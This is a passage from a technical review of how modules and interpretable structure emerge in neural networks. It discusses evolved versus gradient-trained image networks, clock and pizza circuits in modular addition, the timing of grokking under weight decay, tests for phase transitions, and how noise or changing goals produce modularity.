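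The inputs are pixel positions, so each hidden unit's activity can be displayed as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patches, and the two halves of the picture matched only at the output. Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed an eye, whereas in the trained network the changes distorted the picture without recognisable meaning.

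The trained network's units had become different from one another, and the network had many more distinct patterns of activity than the evolved network, which had 24. If differentiation alone made units easy to read, the trained network should have been the easier of the two.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes could build on that symmetry. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to explain the contrast. When earlier researchers used the algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals.

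The extension to language models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in three others. They take this as a sign that the model used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that the mechanisms had merged or only that each had improved. A model's errors aren't enough to tell which happened. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can give the same results on ordinary data but different results when someone intervenes on them.

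### Replies to the skull experiment

One objection is that gradient descent may need only the right architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Many of the retrained network's units became symmetric, but it never recovered the original's full organisation.

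They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly looked for pairs of units in the same layer with very similar activity, removed one of each pair, and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The results also depended on the network's depth, and the best depth differed from picture to picture.

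Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score was the share of weights that passed this check. The three standard methods scored zero, while removing similar units always gave a positive score. But a weight that doesn't affect the picture would also pass, so the score measures robustness more directly than meaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fracture can be avoided than that the remaining units can be interpreted.

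People's choices may have helped make the evolved networks readable. Picbreeder's visitors never saw the weights, but they selected images whose offspring varied in interesting ways, which may have favoured networks with meaningful weights. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran the process with vision-language models choosing the images instead of people. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network altered the picture smoothly, unlike in the gradient-trained network, but no weight corresponded neatly to a mouth or an eye. The comparison covers only one skull, but it suggests that open-ended search reduces fracture without necessarily producing parts that people can name.

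The distinction may matter even when the outputs are the same, because it may affect how much a network forgets when it is trained further. Lehman and Stanley (2026) test this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their simplest example is the function y = |x|. A network can compute it with a single weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero, so learning a new slope from positive inputs alone also corrects the negative side. If a network stores the two sides separately, changing the slope on one side doesn't automatically update the other.

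Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on part of their inputs, first towards a variation and then back towards the original. Unified networks forgot substantially less about the inputs left out of this retraining, both for functions like this one and for images. The advantage depends on the new examples fitting how the network has divided up its task, and too large a change can break even a unified representation. The result supports the idea that internal organisation has practical consequences, but the unified networks were designed by hand or came from Picbreeder, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

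### The clock and the pizza

Even a full description of one network's method may not apply to a very similar network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. They used 59 numbers instead of 12, and in the networks they analysed most closely, training had arranged these numbers in circles.

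Networks with standard attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input, the network instead used the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction.

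The algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c for the sum of a and b:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angular step that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

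Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention could depend on the input. The networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, which moved towards stronger attention as the networks became wider. Accuracy was perfect on both sides, so test results would not have revealed the switch. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular arrangements, as did about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular solutions largely unexplained.

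A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that clocks and pizzas are less different than they appear, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number by combining several partial clues about it. In a pizza network, one group of units favours answers about four places apart on the dial. Other groups favour different spacings, and together they single out the right answer. If this is correct, one abstract description covers both networks, but predicting what happens when a particular unit fails still requires knowing which version the network uses.

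### Directions instead of units

People who think modules are interpretable can accept most of these findings and reply that meaning may lie in directions or subspaces rather than single units, as in the linear networks with low-rank shared weights. Each atom of a sparse autoencoder is a candidate for such a direction.

Kumar and colleagues considered this reply for the skull. They argue that no rotation is likely to turn such irregular, finely patterned activity into eyes and mouths. They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most, and saw no sign of unified features. But this test could miss features in superposition. In the pentagon, activity varies equally in every direction, so the analysis could not pick out the five arrows. In another test, they changed all the weights together along random directions, which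 does not depend on choosing a basis. This is stronger evidence that the trained network lacks useful ways to vary the picture, but it doesn't rule out readable directions in the activity.

The pentagon also shows that a readable direction is not necessarily a module. If an experimenter deletes the direction of feature 1 from the hidden layer and feature 3 is present at full strength, the output for feature 3 falls from 1.09 to 0.19, while the output for feature 2 rises from 0.14 to 0.48. The network's largest output is now for the wrong feature, although the experimenter meant to remove only feature 1. Layers with more dimensions can hold directions that are closer to perpendicular, which reduces this damage. A more careful intervention would first check whether feature 1 is present and subtract its arrow only if it is. On this view, a module is a direction together with a rule for when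 it is in use.

To count as a module, a direction or subspace would still have to perform an identifiable share of the network's computation, and intervening on it would have to produce the effects its description predicts. The circles in modular addition come close to this standard. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle from a pizza network, the network answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91.4 per cent.

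The same network contained three more circles, which Zhong and colleagues could also describe with a formula. On their own, these circles gave the right answer only 16.7 per cent of the time, and they had little influence on the full network's predictions. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to cover the sums that the main circles got wrong, and that weight decay later weakened them. A direction can therefore remain easy to read after the network has largely stopped using it.

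## Is the change sudden, and what sets its timing?

If units separate at a transition, a module should form at a definite moment, but if structure builds up gradually, that moment depends on which measurement a researcher chooses. Grokking is the best case for comparing these views because, for one simple task, researchers know both when test accuracy jumps and what mechanism produces the right answers.

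### The circuit behind the jump

The task is modular addition, the wrap-around sums described earlier. A network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. It soon memorises the training sums but gets almost all the others wrong. Thousands of steps later, its test accuracy rises quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers solve the task after the jump. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of wa. Here w is 2πk/p, where p is the modulus (the number of positions on the dial) and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then uses the identity

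cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine to find the angle of the sum. This is the clock algorithm described earlier, and it gives each candidate answer the same clock score. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. An answer that almost ties at one frequency falls behind at the others.

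Nanda and colleagues confirmed this description by ablating parts of the Fourier representation, so the mechanism is legible in the sense used here. But it is spread across the embedding, attention and later layers, and no single unit contains it.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) first identifies the final circuit, then looks for it earlier in training. One measure is the loss when only the final network's main frequencies contribute to the output. This loss falls smoothly before grokking, the sudden jump in test accuracy. The paper divides training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, when the network removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, places grokking in the cleanup phase. The circuit has already formed by then, but noise from the memorised solution has been obscuring its output.

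The circuit therefore doesn't appear at a single moment. It starts to form well before it determines the network's answers, and someone who knew which frequencies to track could detect it in between. But the researchers took those frequencies from the finished network, so nobody would have known which ones to track during training.

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) uses a measure that does not require knowing the circuit. The researchers trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on sums modulo 97 and grouped neurons with similar activity into ten clusters. They then measured synergy, the information that clusters carry jointly but not separately. Synergy peaked before test accuracy rose. When the researchers trained the most synergistic group of neurons alone, it learned to generalise about as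 well as the full network. However, in the networks with the clearest early peak, the remaining neurons did not do much worse on their own, so the result is not strong evidence of an early module.

### Thirty-seven steps and nine thousand

Using the same kind of probe as before, Yang measured the delay in one-layer transformers trained on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 97. With a weight decay of 1.0, the state in which all the probe's centres coincide lost stability at about step 37. The networks had memorised the training sums by about step 250, but test accuracy didn't jump until about step 8,900. Around the same time, the variation in activity within each answer, relative to the variation between answers, fell about 20,000-fold in a few hundred steps.

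Yang concludes that the network becomes able to generalise within about 40 steps and then spends thousands of steps escaping from a saddle. With a weight decay of 0.1, the escape took about 147,000 steps. In a curve fitted to six levels of weight decay, the escape time is proportional to the decay raised to the power −1.23, so halving the decay makes the escape take about 2.3 times as long.

The early loss of stability does little to explain the late jump. It occurred in every run, including three without weight decay that had not generalised by the end of training, and weight decay barely affected its timing. In Yang's equation, the centres also separate faster the further the probe's precision rises above its critical value. The runs without decay should therefore have escaped first, because they ended furthest above that value, at about 430 times it, compared with about 90 times for runs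 with a decay of 1.0.

Yang argues that the network needs weight decay to leave the saddle. In the two-unit equation, however, weight decay lowers the growth rate of a gap, which would lengthen the wait. An explanation based on a growing gap therefore also needs to account for why more decay shortens the wait.

### A delay without a split

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) gives a simpler explanation that doesn't require any units to separate, and works it out exactly for linear models. When a model has more weights than its training examples can determine, its weights can change in some directions without changing its training predictions. The training error is therefore unaffected, and only weight decay acts in these directions. With ordinary gradient descent, each step shrinks this part of the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is now the weight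 decay. This part also affects predictions on new inputs, and the test error falls as it shrinks.

If this part has size c₀ after memorisation and the test predictions become good once it falls to c₁, the wait is

t = ln(c₀/c₁)/(ηλ)

Yang's runs used a learning rate of 0.001. At a decay of 1.0, this part of the weights would therefore shrink to 37 per cent of its size every 1,000 steps. At a decay of 0.1, the same shrinkage would take 10,000 steps. The table compares Yang's results with this natural period, 1/(ηλ).

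| Weight decay | Average step of the jump | Wait in natural periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 14.7 |

The wait varies about 17-fold, but only about twofold when measured in natural periods. The simpler explanation therefore predicts most of the effect of weight decay in these runs.

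Other experiments give slightly different powers. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), with 12 runs per setting, the delay scaled as weight decay to the power −1.02. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the jump came at step 12,700 with a weight decay of 0.1 and at step 2,100 with a weight decay of 1.0, a power of about −0.8. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate. Yang presents −1.23 as a fit to one set of experiments, not a prediction of the bifurcation theory, so it doesn't confirm that theory.

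Generalisation can also be delayed in models that never change how they represent their inputs. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews several examples, including a proof for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Ridge regression has no hidden units that could specialise. In modular addition the Fourier circuit does form, but a late jump in test accuracy is not enough to show when.

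### Runs that may have stopped too soon

Yang takes the runs without weight decay as evidence that a network can't escape without it. But those runs stopped at 50,000 steps, and the runs with decays of 0.1 and 0.2 took much longer than that to escape, on average. If Yang had stopped them at 50,000 steps, they would also have looked like failures. The fitted curve predicts an infinite wait at zero decay, as any curve of this form does, but Yang didn't test it with any decay between 0 and 0.1. At a decay of 0.01, the curve predicts a wait of about 2.6 million steps.

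Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, measured the overall size of a network's weights when it grokked without interference. In new runs, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold them at a chosen multiple of that size. Networks held above the natural size still generalised, but each additional 10 per cent roughly doubled the delay. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would have made long delays look like failures to generalise, wrongly suggesting a limit on weight size. Rescaling the weights only once hardly changed the timing, because training soon restored their usual size. The effect carried over only partly to a second task, and it changed with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations.

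A network without weight decay can also stop learning because of rounding errors. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this to the softmax function, which turns the scores for candidate answers into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. After memorising the training sums, the network can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger. Once the correct answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's by about 16, the wrong answer's term is too small to change the sum in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. When this happens with every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero and the correct answer no longer produces a gradient.

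Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had only memorised their training data then grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew. They also removed the part of each update that only enlarged the output scores, and the networks generalised without a long memorisation phase. Weight decay is therefore unnecessary for grokking in these networks. Yang's runs without decay may have needed more time, more precise arithmetic or both.

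### How a score can create a jump

The way researchers score a model can make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a model has to produce ten tokens correctly and gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is q¹⁰. When q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, this chance rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent. A smaller rise in q, from 0.8 to 0.99, then brings it to 90 per cent. If q rose steadily during training, a graph of complete answers would still show a long flat stretch and then a steep rise.

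Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that all-or-nothing scores could jump while the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* says they did not rule out real discontinuities, and reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output.

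Later work suggests that the scores explain some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined multiple-choice tests using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Even on this continuous measure, performance began to improve only when the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. That bend in the curve doesn't by itself identify the cause.

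*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seeds. On an addition task, it scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously with the model's predictions. The runs still fell into separate groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. An average over such runs could rise smoothly even if each run switched from one group to the other. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that some discontinuities remain under continuous scores.

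In modular addition, accuracy records only whether the network ranks the right answer first. The test loss is continuous, yet it also falls sharply, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole jump. However, the network was making progress before the improvement showed up in either measure.

### How starting weights decide which unit wins

A unit may become specialised because of small advantages at the start of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism of this kind to explain how the Fourier features emerge from random starting weights. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied such advantages directly by controlling the starting weights and measuring how many units the trained network relied on.

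They began with a linear network that has two hidden units and one output. Both units learn the same target, and each can reduce what is left for the other to learn. For a unit with outgoing weight h and incoming weights w, the imbalance q = h² − ‖w‖² stays constant during training if the steps are small. With standardised inputs, the unit's learning speed depends on

k = √(4s² + q²)

where s is the strength of the link between input and output in the data. If s is 1, a unit with no imbalance has a k of 2, while one with an imbalance of 3 has a k of about 3.6. If the faster unit finishes before the slower one gets going, it does all the work and the slower one stays idle.

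The researchers then used a teacher with one hidden unit and a student with two. They set the student's outgoing weights to r·cos θ and r·sin θ, where r is their overall size and θ sets how it is split, from all on one unit at 0 degrees to equal shares at 45 degrees. After training, they measured specialisation with an entropy that combines each unit's shares of the incoming and outgoing weights. This entropy is zero when only one unit contributes and about 0.69 when both contribute equally.

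The inequality between the outgoing weights had the largest effect for both ReLU and sigmoidal units, although the overall sizes of the weights also mattered. With suitable starting weights, a ReLU student specialised while a sigmoidal student did not. This reversed a 2019 finding by Goldt and colleagues, which had linked specialisation to the choice of activation function. The result is consistent with the equilibrium calculations for ReLU and sigmoidal units, because those average over all possible students and so leave out the influence of the starting weights.

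In these experiments, however, specialisation means only that one student unit has taken over, which is what a low entropy shows. The teacher has a single unit, so there are no separate functions to divide among the student's units. Unequal outgoing weights also break the symmetry before training begins, and training enlarges the difference.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from it, on pictures of simple objects that vary in properties such as shape and colour. When they started most of the encoder's layers with smaller weights and its last layer with correspondingly larger ones, the numbers tended to track separate properties more closely. The reconstruction error barely changed. In one example, changing a number altered a single property when the starting weights were small,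 but a mixture of properties when they were large. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. It suggests that starting weights can affect how readable a representation is even when the network's error stays almost the same.

### Tests for a true transition

A steep curve from one network can't establish a phase transition, because in physics a true jump or kink appears only in the limit of infinite size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for an order parameter that changes more sharply as the width, data or computing power grows, and that is different from the score being explained. Some researchers use "phase transition" more loosely. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) applies the term to grokking, although its measure of how the coordination of gradient updates scales with network size rises continuously, from 0.90 to 1.20.

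Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether the change sharpens with size in networks trained on modular addition. They treated the modulus p as the system's size and varied the fraction of sums used for training. Their order parameter compares the variance of the network's activations along the five widest directions with that along all the others. Across 50 runs at each setting, this parameter rose more steeply for larger p. They also calculated the Binder cumulant, a ratio of the parameter's moments, for each p. If there is a transition, the curves for different p should cross near the same critical training fraction. They crossed at about 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.42 in a more detailed follow-up.

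A second sign of a transition is a diverging response, in which a small push has an ever larger effect as the system nears the critical point. In the earlier equation with a constant push, a push that holds the gap near 0.001 when g is −0.01 holds it near 0.01 when g is −0.001, ten times closer to the critical point. Random fluctuations grow in the same way in an equilibrium system. Bi and colleagues found that the peak variation in the order parameter between runs grew with p, and that a power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levelled off.

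This is the best evidence that grokking involves more than a fast but smooth change, though it covers a modest range of sizes (p reached 397) and uses only one levelling-off curve for comparison. The experiment varied the amount of data and measured networks late in training, so it doesn't show that the jump within a single run is a transition. The order parameter also doesn't detect a broken permutation symmetry, because activity can become concentrated in a few directions whether or not individual units specialise.

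The type of transition is also unresolved. In a first-order transition, runs near the critical point should fall into two groups, one on each side of the jump. For the two largest values of p, the Binder cumulant became negative, as it can in a first-order transition, but the runs still formed one group.

First-order transitions can also show hysteresis, the dependence on history described earlier. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this in a small linear network with two features to learn. They used the same training settings from different starting weights. Starting from random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. Starting from weights trained under a stronger penalty on large weights, it stayed in a state with only one feature for about 5,500 passes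 before suddenly learning the second. The time it took to leave this state also depended on the learning rate, as expected if gradient noise carried the network over a barrier.

This shows that trapping can cause a grokking-like delay, but the researchers created the trap deliberately, and the network that started from random weights avoided it. Random batches can't explain the waits in Yang's runs either, because Yang used the whole training set at every step.

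A broader attempt to predict waiting times had mixed results. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on modular addition, and 168 of them grokked. The change in free energy was only weakly related to the time between memorisation and generalisation. In toy models of superposition, the relationship was positive or negative depending on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

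Modular addition would allow a more direct test of hysteresis. An experimenter could raise the weight decay until a trained network lost its Fourier circuit, then lower it gradually and record the value at which the circuit returned. The network would need time to settle at each setting, because slow relaxation could otherwise look like hysteresis. With waits of more than 100,000 steps at low decay, the test would take far longer than an ordinary grokking experiment.

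## Do noise, changing tasks and scarce resources produce modules?

The splits described so far depended on the data, the starting weights and the training rule. Some researchers propose that outside pressure, such as noise or a changing task, can also make a uniform network modular. Biologists made this claim first, using terms from physics. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, a review by Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), describes the appearance of modules in living things as a symmetry-breaking phase transition, with modularity as the order parameter.

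### Evolution in a changing environment

*Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (He, Sun and Deem, 2009) simulates individuals that are each a string of 120 elements, which could stand for the amino acids in a protein or the genes in a genome. A structure lists the pairs of elements that affect each other. Random numbers, which represent the environment, set how much each combination adds to or subtracts from the individual's fitness. When the environment changes, the computer redraws each number with probability p, the severity of the change.

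The simulation runs on three timescales. In every round, the strings mutate and exchange blocks of ten neighbouring elements, and the fitter half reproduces. The exchange models horizontal gene transfer, in which genes pass between organisms other than from parent to offspring. The environment changes every 20 rounds. After 10,000 environments, the top 5 per cent of structures, ranked by how well their strings performed, reproduce with small random changes.

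Every structure has 346 adjustable connections, which can move but not increase in number. He and colleagues measure modularity by counting how many lie inside the twelve blocks of ten. A random structure has about 22, and the excess over 22 is the order parameter. When the environment changed with a severity of 0.4, the excess grew steadily. It stayed at zero if the environment never changed or if the strings could not exchange blocks.

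The two conditions work together because a transferred block is useful to its recipient only if the block's value doesn't depend much on the elements around it. When most connections lie inside blocks, a good block remains good after the transfer, so the population adapts faster to each new environment. Selection for fast adaptation then favours modular structures, although no rule rewards modularity directly.

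The evidence for a phase transition is weaker than the evidence for this mechanism. In the simulations, He and colleagues report no critical severity of environmental change at which modularity first appears. Modularity grew roughly in proportion to the severity and frequency of change, until changes came more often than every five rounds and the population could no longer keep up. The modular state was also incomplete. When they started with nearly all 346 connections inside blocks, random mutations brought the number below 316.

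It's also doubtful that the symmetry breaks spontaneously. Lorenz and colleagues identify it as the permutation symmetry of the connections, the freedom to renumber the elements, and say it can break because gene transfer acts along a line. But a rule that moves neighbours together already treats some pairs differently from others, which resembles the constant push h in the equation for explicit symmetry breaking. The simulation's linear growth fits this reading, since a constant push produces linear growth, while a small gap in the pitchfork equation grows exponentially. But He and colleagues attribute the linear growth to the long distance from the final state.

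Modularity also grew when the exchanged pieces had random lengths and starting positions. This makes the result more general, but it also means that no block boundary is special, so the count could rise just because connections become shorter, without separate modules forming.

Comparisons of real organisms agree with the trend. In a study of 117 bacterial species cited by He and colleagues, species from more variable habitats had more modular metabolic networks. He and colleagues also sorted the proteins of a bacterium and a yeast by estimated age and found that the protein interaction networks became more modular as newer proteins joined. These are correlations, and the second depends on estimating a protein's age from its amino acids. None of this work tested whether a person could say what an individual module does.

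### Goals that share their parts

Kashtan and Alon (2005) changed the task in a more orderly way, evolving logic circuits and small neural networks towards alternating goals that shared subgoals. According to Lorenz and colleagues, modules appeared under these goals and evolution went faster. Under a fixed goal, no modules appeared, and circuits that started out modular soon lost their modularity. Goals that changed at random did not produce modules either.

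A later model by Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, shows why. An individual is a table of weights A that turns an input v into an output Av, and its fitness is

F = −ε·‖A‖² − ‖Av − u‖²

apart from a constant. Here u is the desired output, and ε sets the cost of large weights.

The smallest example has two inputs, one output and two weights, a₁ and a₂. The first goal is to return 1 for the inputs (1, 1). Any two weights that add up to 1 achieve this, but the penalty on large weights favors making both about ½. The second goal is to return 1 for (1, −1), and the best weights for it alone are about ½ and −½. Only the weights 1 and 0 satisfy both goals, and with them the output depends only on the first input. Alternating between the goals therefore leads to this modular solution, while optimizing for either goal alone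 would not.

This example has no threshold. If ε is 0.1 and the goals alternate rapidly, the best value of a₂ is 0.48 when the second goal never applies, 0.14 when it applies a tenth of the time, and 0 when it applies half the time. The symmetry breaking is also explicit, because the second goal treats the two inputs differently. Lorenz and colleagues call this "templated modularity" because the goals already contain the division that appears in the network. Someone who knows the subgoals can make a good guess about what each module does, but still needs to test it.

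A changing target does not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks whose target pattern of gene activity alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings tested, even in a version where only half the genes took part in the contest.

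### Networks that must tolerate errors

Noise can produce modules while the task stays fixed. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved Boolean networks, whose nodes are either 0 or 1. A table determines each node's next value from the current values of a few other nodes. After each update, noise flips each node with a probability of about 1 in 100. A network's fitness depends on how often a chosen node holds the right answer several steps later.

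With a single AND task (return 1 only if both inputs are 1), the networks evolved error-correcting codes. In a typical eight-node network, all eight nodes settle into one pattern for the answer 0 and the opposite pattern for the answer 1. If up to three nodes flip, the network is still closer to the correct pattern, and its wiring usually restores that pattern within a step or two. Across 150 populations that started from random networks, the median error rate was almost ten times lower than the rate at which single nodes flipped.

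The researchers then gave the networks two unrelated AND tasks at once. With noise, the networks evolved into two unconnected groups, one for each task, while under otherwise identical settings without noise they looked like random graphs. McCourt and colleagues suggest that noise penalises connections because errors travel along them. A link between the two tasks would serve no purpose and would let an error in one spoil the other.

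The network doesn't form separate memory modules when its task can't be divided. In a version where the result of one AND fed into another, only three combinations of outputs were possible, and the network stored them in a single pattern spread over all its nodes. Noise therefore selects for robustness, and modules form when they are an efficient way to achieve it.

The experiment compares noise with no noise, so it can't locate a critical noise level. In a related test on simulated gene networks, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that the more often a disturbance altered the network's starting state, the more modularity tended to increase after selection for a second target.

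McCourt and colleagues did not test legibility, but their codes would complicate such a test. Flipping one node has almost no lasting effect because the others correct it. An experimenter who disabled nodes one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they hold the answer. A fair ablation test of a network built to tolerate damage has to disable the whole group.

### Noise that grows with activity

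Boolean networks evolve by mutation and selection, whereas most artificial networks learn by gradient descent. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) tested whether noise has the same effect under gradient descent. The network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output had to equal a different nonlinear function of one input, so the ideal solution was four separate channels.

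In one set of experiments, each unit's activity h received noise during training, with variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was 0, the noise had the same strength at every activity level, and no modules formed. When α was 1 or 2, the hidden units separated into four groups with different inputs. Setting α to 1 imitates the roughly Poisson-distributed firing of some biological neurons. Dropout also produced modules, because the error from switching off a unit grows with its activity.

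For a network with one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues calculate how much the noise adds to the average squared error. It is

σ² · Σᵢ (sum of squared outgoing weights of unit i) · |hᵢ|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, this is ordinary weight decay on the outgoing weights, which is indifferent to whether the units mix their inputs.

For example, two linear units can pass on two signals, x₁ and x₂, either separately or mixed. In the separate arrangement, each unit carries one signal. In the mixed arrangement, the units carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the outgoing weights undo the mixture. When α is 0 or 2, both arrangements add the same error. When α is 1, the better arrangement depends on the data. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the error (in units of σ²) is 1 for separate units and 1.41 for mixed ones. If both signals are 1, it is 2 for separate units and 1.41 for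 mixed ones. Under Poisson-like noise, separate units therefore add less error when the signals rarely occur together. In line with this, Qian and colleagues obtained modules in a linear network when each training example had only one nonzero input.

The calculation is only approximate for the main network, which is nonlinear. Intuitively, a mixed network has to cancel the effects of irrelevant inputs. For example, an irrelevant input might make one unit contribute 5 to an output and another contribute −5. Without noise, the two cancel. With α at 2 and noise of 10 per cent, each contribution varies by about 0.5, so the typical error is about 0.7. Separate channels avoid this error because the irrelevant input never reaches the output.

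A penalty based on the same formula produced modules without noise, while ordinary weight decay did not. The penalty worked less well with tanh and sigmoidal units, whose response flattens at high activity. The modules also changed with the task. When the task required the network to mix two inputs before applying the functions, the first layer formed three groups and the later layers formed four.

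### A threshold in the data

As the noise grew stronger, the modules became more distinct, but the network's error also increased. Qian and colleagues found something closer to a critical point when they varied the amount of training data. They used the penalty instead of noise and trained networks on tasks with different numbers of independent inputs, D. Their measure of modularity rose along an S-shaped curve, and they took the curve's midpoint, N*, as the transition point.

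N* grew exponentially with D. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. If it needs about m examples along each dimension, the total is roughly proportional to D·m^D. For m = 5, D·m^D is 50 when D is 2, 2,500 when D is 4 and about 94,000 when D is 6. In the committee machine, the critical amount of data for ReLU units grew only in proportion to the number of weights. But that student already had the same form as its teacher, whereas this network has to learn which of many possible functions is the target.

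Unlike the study of grokking with different moduli, Qian and colleagues did not test whether the curve sharpens as the networks grow, so the curve's midpoint is not yet established as a critical point. Their measure also compares the units' incoming connections but does not follow any particular pair of units as they split.

Johnston and Fusi (2026) found in *When and why modular representations emerge* that networks learning tasks with context-dependent rules formed specialised groups of units only when the input was low-dimensional. The networks needed no built-in separation, so modules can form without outside pressure.

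### What a separate channel computes

In another experiment, which bears on legibility, Qian and colleagues gave a network two separate channels from the start, one for each input, whose results met in a shared part. They trained it on a bell-shaped function, exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)), using only points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign. If the channels learned the natural parts of this function, each should compute the square of its input, up to scaling and an added constant.

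They did, and the network usually predicted the function correctly where the signs differed. Networks without separate channels did much worse there. This tests legibility because the expected function of each channel was known in advance.

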